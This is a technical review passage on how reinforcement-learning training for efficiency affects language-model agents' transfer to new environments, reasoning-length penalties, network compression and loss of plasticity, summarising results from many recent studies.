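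One pair of runs looks much like a trade-off between efficiency in the training environment and the ability to adapt to new ones. Without written reasoning, the warmed-up model gained 60.7 points in Sokoban instead of 35.7, but did worse in all three other environments (9.2 instead of 20.0 in ALFWorld, 25.8 instead of 34.0 in WebShop, and 7.8 instead of 13.0 in SciWorld). The larger gain in Sokoban can't have caused the worse results elsewhere, because the agent that trained for 300 steps with reasoning gained even more in Sokoban and did better than the agent without reasoning in all three. The pattern also didn't repeat with the other starting model, which learned Sokoban less well without reasoning. The agents that trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so some of the decline may come from acting without reasoning in an unfamiliar environment rather than from the training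 itself.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the decline Liu and colleagues measured is forgetting. The original model could hardly use WebShop. Twenty steps of training there raised its score to 34.4%, and training elsewhere then lowered it to about 15%, which is still better than the original model. Xi and colleagues compared their agents with the original models, so they would have counted this result as a gain.

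Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell in environments where the starting model had no earlier training. These were ALFWorld and Sokoban for the first starting model and Sokoban for the second, and they account for seven of the 18 comparisons. Five of those scores fell and two rose slightly, with an average loss of 4.3 points. Dependence on lists of valid actions can't explain these losses either, because all four environments provide such lists in both training and testing.

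It is also odd that Liu and colleagues saw a lot of forgetting while Xi and colleagues saw little. One likely reason is that the agents had not learned the first skill equally well. In Xi and colleagues' sequential experiments, the agent trained in the first environment until it stopped improving. In Liu and colleagues' study, the agent that lost much of its WebShop skill had learned it in only 20 steps.

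The imitation warm-up fits this account. After training in Sokoban, the first starting model lost 56% of its WebShop success rate and the warmed-up one lost 11%. After training in WebShop, they lost 58% and 22% of their ALFWorld success rate. The paper gives conflicting WebShop scores for agents trained in ALFWorld, with 15.2 and 30.5 in the main results but 10.8 and 17.8 in the comparison of starting models. With either set of scores, the warmed-up model lost a smaller share.

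The warm-up protected performance only in the environments it included. It did not include Sokoban, where the warmed-up model lost about a third of its success rate after training in ALFWorld or WebShop, while the other starting model improved slightly. The warm-up used ALFWorld and WebShop runs without filtering them for success, so the model seems to have benefited just from exposure to those environments, including its own failures in them.

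The choice of language model probably also matters. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. On a puzzle called BoxNet, the Qwen model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while the Gemma model's fell. These were written problems with no environment to act in, and only the Gemma model had already been tuned to follow instructions. Even so, the result shows that the training data alone doesn't determine how performance changes on other tasks.

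Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of how this can happen. Suppose a model answers a question by first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Training strengthens a set S of strategies that worked on similar training problems, and suppresses the rest. If M is the set of strategies that work on a new problem x′, and π₀ gives the original model's probabilities, then under idealised conditions the trained model's chance of choosing a strategy that works is

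$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M\mid x')=\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M\mid x')}{\pi_0(S\mid x')}$$

For example, suppose a model can use four strategies, training keeps only A and B, and the new problem needs B or C. One model initially uses A, B, C and D with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 10% and 40%, so it has a 50% chance of choosing a strategy that works. Training raises this to 80% (40 out of 50). A second model uses them with probabilities of 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. It also starts at 50%, but training lowers it to 20% (10 out of 50). The same training can therefore help one model and hurt another with the same initial score, depending on which strategies each already favored. Something similar could explain why BabyAI helped the 3B Qwen model in WebShop and hurt the 7B one, although nobody has tested the theory on those agents.

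### Interfaces and richer environments

*One Task, Many Interfaces* points out that the training objective gives the same reward whether an agent bases its choice on the task or on how the tools are presented. The objective alone therefore can't stop an agent from tying its skill to the particular tools it practised with.

The damage seems to depend on the training method. The agents that failed when actions were only renamed had learned by imitating recorded runs. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, one such agent's WebShop score fell from 61.2 to below 5. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared imitation directly with reinforcement learning in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. They trained a 4B Qwen model on one set of tools and tested it on the same kind of tasks with 11 rewritten sets, for instance with several tools merged into one.

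Imitation lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points on one rewritten set and by 5 to 13 points on four others. Reinforcement learning lowered none of them, but on the hardest, where agents had to look up each tool's arguments before using it, success rose only from 7% to 13%. After reinforcement learning on a mixture that included this version, it reached 75%. The untrained model had also done badly on this version, so an agent's failure with a new interface does not necessarily show that training made it worse.

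Other studies of reinforcement learning mostly report gains outside the training environment, though the gains vary widely in size. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks raised average scores in unfamiliar tool domains by about one point. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks in a simulated computer-parts company. Its success rate on new tasks at the same company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside benchmarks rose by 4.5, 7.4 and 6.8 points. The 7.4-point gain was in another customer-service simulation.

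Mehta and colleagues credit the improvement to the quality, diversity and realism of their environment. They work for Surge AI, which built it, and they trained in no other environment for comparison. Their result shows that training in a single rich environment can help elsewhere, but not which of its features caused the improvement. Liu and colleagues, who did compare environments, found that realism made little difference.

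Two further results concern abilities that may carry over more easily than acting does. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands. The model's predictions also improved by 5.0 to 11.8 points in three other domains, including web search, and the gains appeared within the first 10 training steps. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trained agents on sequences of four tasks in a single grid game and reports preliminary signs of improvement in two domains the agents had never seen.

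### Practising on a general-purpose computer

People do many kinds of work on a computer, so training an agent in that one environment might avoid much of the conflict. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the maths experiment, gave models an isolated virtual computer with a command line, a file editor and a way to declare the task finished. They trained two Qwen models there on questions about encyclopedia entries, fiction, news, exams and other texts. The texts were in files, often split up or mixed with irrelevant ones, so the agent had to search for what it needed. The reward depended only on the final answer.

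The table gives scores on the same kind of virtual computer, in subjects that the training didn't target.

| Test | 4B model before | 4B model after | 30B model before | 30B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 53.3 | 41.5 | 42.7 |
| Physics | 25.6 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 56.7 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| Long documents | 10.5 | 17.6 | 23.9 | 36.1 |
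| Following instructions | 29.0 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| Software engineering | 11.2 | 12.8 | 45.0 | 48.0 |

The smaller model improved on every test. The larger one, which already used the computer well, improved on five and got worse on two, although the paper describes its gains as consistent. The tools were the same in training and testing, so the tests measured transfer to new subjects, not to new interfaces. Without the computer, the smaller model still did slightly better than before training on five of six tests and no worse on the sixth.

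Cheng and colleagues also varied the subjects the 4B model was trained on. Training on software engineering alone gave the best software score, 17.4, but the physics score fell from 25.6 to 21.2 and scores in three other subjects fell by up to 1.5 points. Training on mathematics alone, which is just as narrow a subject, improved all seven scores. The choice of training subject may therefore matter more than the number of subjects. Solving maths problems on a computer presumably develops skill in calculation and checking, which are useful in many other subjects.

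The 4B model also became much more efficient. Its average run fell from 23.7 turns to 7.0, while all its scores rose. Before training, it had explored the computer without achieving much, and only 2.9% of its turns involved working with files. Training raised that share to 7.3%. The number of these turns fell only slightly, from roughly 0.7 per task to 0.5, so most of the turns it dropped had not been spent gathering information. The larger model wasted fewer turns before training, and its runs grew slightly longer, from 9.5 turns to 10.0.

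## What happens when efficiency itself is rewarded?

Most of the agents described so far were rewarded for succeeding, and any gain in speed was a by-product. For example, a small model trained in BabyAI came to need fewer than half as many turns. Rewarding efficiency itself is a more direct test of whether efficiency harms adaptability. Developers usually do this by deducting a little reward for every action an agent takes, or for every token a language model writes before it answers.

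### Penalties for each step

In a control task, the simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 for success and deducts a small amount c for each step, so a successful run of T steps earns 1 − cT. The agent then gains by skipping any step that raises its chance of success by less than c. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) formalises this for language-model agents. Each exploratory action reduces the final reward, so an agent that rarely needs to explore in training may lose the habit, like the robot that stopped checking its corridor.

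*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* comes close to testing a step penalty under a distribution shift. The agent with a small extra penalty for wasteful actions gained new information from more of its actions and found the target object more often than the agent without one. The benefit was as large in unseen scenes as in familiar ones. But new scenes are a mild shift, and a step penalty would apply to every action.

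A good test also needs a control agent trained for success alone, because that training can reduce exploration too. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents explored three environments for up to 100 steps without a task. A four-billion-parameter model discovered 28.5% of the key places, objects and states before ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks, and 18.8% afterward. If researchers compared an agent rewarded for speed with only its untrained version, they might blame the speed reward for a decline like this one.

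### When a guess pays better than a solution

Much more evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning costs time and money, so developers often penalise it. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the usual form of the reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}1-\lambda\ell & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

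Here ℓ is the length of the response in tokens and λ is a small factor.

Suppose λ is 0.0001, and a 200-token guess is right 25% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.25 × 0.98, or about 0.25. If a careful solution takes 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time, its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the model should work the problem out. If an equally reliable solution takes 8,000 tokens, its expected reward is only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is lower than the guess's. Guessing is better once the solution takes more than about 7,300 tokens. Halving λ would raise the expected reward of the 8,000-token solution to 0.54 and make it the better choice again.

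Now suppose the model moves to a new domain where guesses are right only 5% of the time. The long solution is better there even with the original penalty, but a model that has learned to guess may keep guessing.

### How length penalties damage reasoning

Difficult problems tend to need long solutions, which lose the most reward. GRPO can make this worse, because it reinforces an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average for the same problem. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem eight times and succeeds twice, once in 4,000 tokens and once in 9,000. With λ at 0.0001, the two successes earn 0.6 and 0.1, and the average over all eight attempts is 0.09. The longer solution is only about 0.01 above the average, so training barely reinforces it, even though most attempts failed. Without the penalty, both successes would have been 0.75 above the average.

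*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports results that fit this account. Adding a fixed penalty for each reasoning step lowered a small model's score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, from 32.5 to 25.2. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, the score fell only from 85.7 to 83.7.

Peng and colleagues, however, found the largest drop in accuracy on the easiest test. They trained a model on competition problems with a plain length penalty. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, its average response shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 31.1% to 27.5%. A fixed penalty can evidently remove reasoning that even easy problems need.

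Penalising wrong answers for their length also teaches the model to give shorter wrong answers. When every attempt at a question is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length. GRPO divides differences in reward by their spread, so even a tiny penalty has as much effect as a large one. If two wrong attempts take 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, the shorter one scores +1 and the longer one −1.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a bonus for short correct answers and varied the weight of a length term for wrong ones. Before this training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and used an average of 5,553 tokens.

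| Weight on wrong answers | Accuracy after 1,200 steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| None, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Across all the experiments, training collapsed in all eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers and in one of the six without it. The table alone is weaker evidence, because one of its two runs without the term also collapsed. The printed formula for the wrong-answer term is also −β(1 − ℓ/L), where β is the weight, ℓ is the answer's length and L is the maximum length. This gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, the opposite of what the explanation requires. Either the formula contains a misprint or those runs collapsed for another reason. A separate run with an ordinary penalty on all answers also collapsed, to 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens.

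Even a cautious penalty can do harm if training continues for too long. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) penalised a response only if it was longer than the median and the model had just solved the same problem in every attempt. This worked well at first, but in every long run accuracy eventually collapsed, and the model gave wrong answers immediately with no reasoning. Their explanation is that a problem the model always fails is exempt from the length penalty, and GRPO gives no negative signal when all attempts fail equally. They therefore recommend stopping early and then training for accuracy again.

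Collapse doesn't always make responses shorter. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) penalized length in the reward for both right and wrong answers. A four-billion-parameter model at first gave shorter responses without losing accuracy. Its responses then grew longer again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. The researchers suspect that further training had damaged the model's ability to complete a valid solution.

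### Is the penalty to blame?

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that poor optimisation, not the length penalty, caused earlier losses of accuracy. They used the simplest penalty, truncation, which gives zero reward to any response over a fixed limit, here 4,000 tokens. Early in training, about half of the questions produced no reward, mostly because every attempt was too long. Rewards were noisy, and entropy fell as the model settled on a narrow set of responses.

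They changed the training algorithm in three ways. They measured the spread of rewards across a whole batch of questions instead of within each question, and left out questions on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. They also relaxed a limit on how much each update could strengthen unlikely words. The old limit had often blocked words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to begin a new line of reasoning.

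With these changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses shrank by 77%, from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, and a 7-billion-parameter model's shrank by 69%. Accuracy rose on all five tests for both models. Shorter responses also leave time for more attempts. The smaller model could write 128 responses in 52 seconds, while the original version took 59 seconds to write one. For 80% of AIME 2024 problems, at least one of the 128 responses was right.

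This shows that a large reduction in length doesn't have to lower accuracy. But when Liu and colleagues tried several penalties with the improved algorithm, they still found a trade-off between the two. A stronger eight-billion-parameter model also lost accuracy on AIME 2024, falling from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers attributed the drop to the public training data and recovered the loss by adding only the largest weight changes, scaled down, to the original model.

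Truncation quickly destroyed the performance of Li and colleagues' model, but this doesn't refute DLER because their method was different. They truncated at a different length for each problem the model had mastered, and they kept the questions with uniform results, which DLER leaves out. Lee and colleagues' results are easier to reconcile with DLER, because they found that penalties with a simple cut-off were stable. Under truncation, a wrong answer earns zero at any length, so the model gains no reward by making its wrong answers shorter.

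### Matching the penalty to the problem

Another remedy is to reduce the penalty on difficult problems. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) multiplied the penalty on correct answers by the share of attempts that succeeded. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, its correct answer receives an eighth of the usual penalty. They compared this with a fixed penalty, using the same 15-billion-parameter model and data. The table gives accuracy in percent, with average tokens in brackets.

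| Test | Domain in training? | Before training | Fixed penalty | Difficulty-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 73.3 (16,600) | 71.7 (11,100) | 78.3 (11,300) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Yes | 61.4 (14,900) | 67.7 (7,000) | 70.8 (7,400) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | No | 68.8 (10,500) | 68.9 (4,500) | 69.8 (5,800) |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | No | 76.4 (3,500) | 75.6 (1,500) | 77.3 (1,900) |

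The difficulty-aware penalty did better on all four tests, though the difference on GPQA is well within the variation between runs. The fixed penalty left accuracy almost unchanged in the domains outside training while cutting length by more than half. Both versions penalised wrong answers in full, yet neither model collapsed, probably because the penalty applied only to responses approaching the length limit, so shortening an already short wrong answer earned no extra reward.

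Peng and colleagues also scaled the penalty by the success rate and compared lengths only among correct answers. With these changes, the model that had done badly on GSM8K averaged 72.2% accuracy with 3,095 tokens, compared with 68.3% and 2,981 tokens under the plain penalty. DLER's version lowered the limit to 2,000 tokens for questions the model solved at least half the time. This shortened responses by a further 15% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one, but the larger model's AIME 2024 score fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

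*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats a longer answer as a sign of a harder problem. A correct answer earned 1 + α/ℓ^γ, where ℓ is its length in tokens and α and γ are constants. With α at 4 and γ at 0.5, shortening an answer from 200 tokens to 100 adds 0.12 to the reward, while shortening one from 8,100 to 8,000 adds only 0.0003. A seven-billion-parameter model trained only on GSM8K lost 2.5 points of accuracy on that dataset as its answers shrank by 87%, but on the harder problems of AIME 2024 it gained a point with 29% fewer tokens.

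He and colleagues compare the accuracy of the shorter half of a model's attempts at each question with that of the longer half, then reward whichever length was more accurate. They had found that length affected accuracy mainly on questions the model solved some of the time, and hardly at all on questions it nearly always solved or nearly always failed.

### Does the damage spread to other domains?

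*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) includes tables showing that studies of length penalties mostly test on mathematics, and sometimes also on programming. The results for DLER, and those of Peng and colleagues and Ling and colleagues, all come from mathematics tests, so they provide no evidence about other domains. The three tests that Lee and colleagues call out-of-domain are harder mathematics tests.

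Li and colleagues ran a proper out-of-domain test by applying their penalty only to mathematics problems and then evaluating a seven-billion-parameter model in five other areas. They deliberately chose a version that had already lost about three points on AIME.

| Test | Change in score | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | −1.7 | −32% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −0.8 | −42% |
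| GPQA (science) | −0.4 | −35% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | +1.1 | −33% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.9 | −23% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +3.7 | −32% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | −1.3 | −22% |

After training, the model wrote less in every domain, but the loss of accuracy mostly did not spread beyond mathematics. Scores fell slightly in mathematics and rose by an average of 0.8 points elsewhere. The programming gain is partly an artefact of the length limit, which had cut off about 18% of the original model's programs but left room for the shorter versions. Without the programming test, the average change outside mathematics is close to zero.

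Other papers report similar results. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained models on mathematics with a length penalty, and the models wrote less on science, common-sense, programming and long-document tasks with little loss of accuracy. *SmartThinker* (2026) reports higher accuracy with shorter responses on general knowledge and programming, and *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports steady or slightly better results on general reasoning and open-ended questions.

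Li and colleagues also tried their method on a 309-billion-parameter model that uses tools to repair software. They penalised the length of its responses but not its number of actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the agent's average run fell from 105,000 tokens to 34,200 and from 96 turns to 46, while its score fell from 72.1 to 70.3. It also wrote 24–44% less on mathematics, programming and science questions, where its scores changed by at most 1.2 points in either direction. This is fairly direct evidence that an agent can become much more efficient without losing general ability. But those other tests were written questions, and the researchers did not test the agent in an unfamiliar environment that it had to explore.

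Training for concise answers can also change behaviour that accuracy doesn't measure. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that other methods had made more concise. One method, L1, trains a model to keep to a length budget. After L1 training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model identified 34.6% of the questions that had no answer in the supplied text, down from 51.0%. This loss is worrying for an agent that must notice when it lacks information. In an eight-billion-parameter model, L1 raised this score from 75.8% to 79.0% but lowered the rate of safe responses to harmful requests from 68.8% to 58.8%.

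Some of the safety loss may come from brevity itself. Instructing the larger model to be concise, with no training, lowered its rate of safe responses to 63.0%. Zeng and colleagues developed a training method that accounts for both safety and length. It shortened reasoning by 19.3% on average with much smaller side effects, so conciseness and trustworthiness don't have to conflict as sharply as they did with L1.

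### Smaller and coarser networks

Developers can also reduce the computing resources an agent needs by compressing its network after training. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes some weights. Both could remove capacity that matters only in unfamiliar situations, though neither changes the agent's reward.

Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, found this pattern in image classifiers of the kind robots use. When they quantised a network called DeiT-small, reducing its weights to four bits, its accuracy stayed at 96.4% on the image styles it had trained on but fell from 68.6% to 64.6% on sketches, a style it hadn't seen. In another test, quantisation lowered the network's accuracy by about one point on ordinary photographs and 5.6 points on photographs with severely altered contrast, so testing only on familiar images would have missed most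 of the loss.

These are some of the worst cases, because the reported results focus on the hardest conditions. Another network, ResNet50, lost almost nothing, but the method only shrank it from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues recovered nearly half of the contrast loss by training a small add-on to the last layer, using only ordinary images. Much of the information needed for unfamiliar images had therefore survived quantisation.

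Pruning can have the opposite effect. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) examined policies for simulated robots whose observations an adversary could alter slightly. Removing weights limits how strongly a policy can react to a small change in its input, which improves its guaranteed robustness. For a hopping robot, robustness improved until about 40% of the weights were gone, after which the loss of ordinary performance outweighed the benefit. Reacting less to small changes protects a robot from faulty sensor readings, but could hurt it in a new environment where a small difference matters.

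## Does heavy training on one task make an agent slower to learn the next?

An agent that starts badly in a new environment can often improve with further training there. The problem is more serious if earlier training has damaged the agent's ability to learn, which researchers call plasticity. Losing plasticity is different from forgetting old skills, and either can happen without the other.

### How a network stops learning

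Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network learned to tell one pair of categories apart, then another pair, and so on through thousands of pairs. The pairs didn't get harder, so a decline in accuracy on new pairs meant the network had become worse at learning. Networks scored up to 88% on the early pairs. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only weight its inputs and add them up.

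In a second test, a network learned five categories of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage the researchers compared it with a fresh network trained on the same categories. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 categories it began to hurt, and by the end the experienced network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

Many units in the experienced network had become inactive. A common type of unit adds up its weighted inputs, outputs the sum if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. If its weights drift until the sum is negative for every input, the output is always zero, and a small change in the weights doesn't affect it. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change would help, so it stops adjusting that unit's weights.

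Weights also tend to grow during long training, which can make each update less effective. Most modern networks rescale the signals in each layer, so the effect of an update depends on its size relative to the weights. Adding 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

The remaining units also became more alike. A hundred units that rise and fall together carry no more information than one. If a new task depends on a distinction that none of them captures, the network has to build a new feature from few useful units. Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network fails to learn a new task, its error surface loses most of its meaningful curvature. Gradient descent, the standard method of following the slope downhill, then makes little progress.

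Agents trained by reward have the same problem. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that agents cycling through a series of Atari games lost the ability to learn good policies. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot with PPO and changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. The robot walked well until the first change, then did worse and worse.

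They also kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and by 20 million it was failing in every episode. Long training in an unchanging environment can therefore ruin a network. But the robot lost its original skill too, so this isn't an example of an agent becoming efficient at one task and slow to learn others. Penalising large weights and continually restarting a few little-used units largely prevented this collapse, so it isn't inherent in neural networks.

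### Too many lessons from too little experience

Training an agent with as little data as possible can also harm its later learning. Each step in an environment takes time, so developers often update the agent's network several times per step to learn more from the same experience. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 100 data points from a simulated four-legged robot, updated the agent's network 100,000 times on only those points, and then trained it normally. The agent still hadn't recovered almost a million steps later. They call the tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias.

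Nobody would normally train an agent that way, but nine updates per step were also enough to make an agent perform poorly. A fresh network learned quickly from that agent's recorded experience, so the problem lay in the old network, not the experience.

Restarting the whole network every 200,000 steps while keeping its recorded experience raised one type of agent's average score on simulated-robot tasks from 501 to 656. Restarts didn't help much on tasks the agent already learned reliably, such as making a simulated cheetah run. Each agent learned a single task throughout, so the experiments show that early experience can block later improvement, but not how the agents would have adapted to a different task.

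### What happens in language models

Language models start with far more varied training than these robots, and the evidence that they lose plasticity is weaker. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese.

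At first, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually it made every model worse at learning it, and the smaller models declined sooner. The three smallest also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task were not necessary. The researchers fitted the start of the decline with

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

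where P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent individual tokens, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. By this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters can train about 6.7 times as long before it starts to decline. A model with 7 billion parameters would reach that point after about 9 trillion tokens. Some models of roughly that size have trained on more, including Llama-3-8B, with 15 trillion. But 7 billion parameters is more than 20 times the size of the largest model in the experiment, so the prediction is speculative.

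The effect was also small. The researchers measured the model's error over the whole course of its Vietnamese training, which doesn't distinguish a model that learns slowly from one that started with a higher error. The usual internal signs didn't reliably track the decline. For example, the 106-million-parameter model got worse over a period when its average weight was shrinking.

A language model can perform worse after fine-tuning if it was first trained on more data, which is easy to confuse with loss of plasticity. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, that had trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The version with more training was better before fine-tuning, but after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was up to 3% worse at following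 them and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. The researchers did not see this in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The researchers' explanation is that longer training makes a model's weights more fragile. In small models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage after longer training. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it can destroy more of what a heavily trained model already knows. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-1B to work with images, versions with more pretraining learned the new skill better but lost more of their old skills.

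Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat Springer and colleagues' findings as evidence of plasticity loss. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) gives almost the opposite interpretation, that models like Springer's are more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones. The image experiment fits this second view better, because the model forgot more without becoming worse at learning.

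There is better evidence that improving a model's current performance can reduce what it gains from later training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a network's weights slightly at each update. In a heavily trained 1-billion-parameter model, raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 0.3 increased prediction error from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did noticeably better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The model with the lower error was therefore the worse starting point for fine-tuning. With less pretraining, though, raising weight decay above 0.1 could improve both prediction error and performance after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues measured how well the models performed after fine-tuning, not how quickly they reached that performance.

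### Reward training can speed up later learning

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) tested more directly whether reward on one task affects how fast a language model learns another. Copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model played a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy was usually rewarded for answering B and then A. A second copy received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered, and reference copies had no reward training. All the copies then learned a similar game with new symbols, in which the correct sequence was sometimes the same and sometimes different.

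The copies whose rewards depended on their answers learned the new game fastest. Their average improvement over training was 3.8 points greater than the reference copies'. They had also developed a very narrow policy in the first game, giving the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds. A narrow policy in one task can therefore be followed by faster learning in another.

In a second experiment, both copies trained on identical answers, but only one copy's rewards depended on them. That copy again learned faster, this time in a new game with three choices at each of three steps. It improved by 8.7 points more on average. The benefit therefore came from more than practising different answers.

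The first phase of training lasted only 64 updates, so these experiments don't rule out harm from much longer training. However, the final scores of Xi and colleagues' sequentially trained agents showed little sign of such harm. Agents that learn by trial and error normally have to try the right sequence before they can learn from its reward. Schulz also removed this obstacle by calculating the expected reward in the new game directly.

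### Reward can reinforce only what an agent tries

Even if an agent's network can still learn well, training can't reward a new behaviour until the agent tries it. As a policy's entropy falls, the agent tries fewer alternatives to its usual behaviour.

For language models, researchers can detect this loss of variety by giving a model several tries at each problem. If p_i is its chance of solving problem i on one try, its average chance of solving a problem at least once in k independent tries is

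$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

where N is the number of problems. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem. Training raises this to 90% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Its average success on one try rises from 20% to 45%, but its success over 20 tries falls from 99% to 50%. It has become more reliable on some problems and lost the ability to solve others by trying again. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* describes how training can produce this pattern in real models.

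A model can score well over many tries without having many useful strategies. If there are 100 possible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 72% chance of being right at least once in 128 tries. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would help separate real strategies from lucky guesses.

Loss of variety can slow later training considerably if it makes success on the new task rare. Suppose a model attempts a task in groups of eight, as with GRPO, and only a success earns reward. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, 83% of groups contain at least one success. If the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 1% do, and the rest provide no signal about what works. A model with the lower chance would need about 100 times as many groups to get the same number containing a success, even if its network learned equally well from each of those. Developers could avoid much of this delay by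 giving the model successful examples to imitate.

### Recovering after a sudden change

In *DIRECT*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2023) tested whether agents that had learned one layout could learn another. The agents had to reach a target without touching lava, and lost a point for every step. PPO agents learned the original layout in about 200,000 steps. The researchers then moved the lava so it blocked the usual route, and trained the agents for up to a million more steps.

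The PPO agents' average score levelled off at around −50, which is roughly what an agent gets for walking straight into the lava. Altmann and colleagues' own method, DIRECT, saves an agent's best runs and rewards the agent for behaving similarly. Agents trained with it averaged about 10, and the best possible score was 40. The researchers suggest that the other agents adapted poorly because their policies were already fitted to the old layout.

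That may be right, but they didn't train a fresh agent on the new layout for comparison, so the new layout may have been harder to learn. Another algorithm, A2C, got stuck walking into lava in the original layout, where it had no earlier habits to overcome. The PPO agents also learned to reach the target when it moved and the lava stayed in place, at least if they received rewards at every step.

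Balloch compared plain PPO with ten versions that added exploration methods. The table shows how many millions of steps some of them needed to recover after three changes. The figures in brackets are the share of runs that recovered from the lava change.

| Method | A different key opens the door | Safe lava becomes deadly | A walking robot's thighs double in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.50 | 2.56 (60%) | 3.40 |
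| NoisyNets | 0.97 | 0.96 (80%) | 1.69 |
| RE3 | 1.21 | 0.90 (20%) | 4.32 |
| DIAYN | 1.52 | 3.65 (30%) | 1.66 |
| ICM | 1.57 | 7.58 (30%) | 4.18 |

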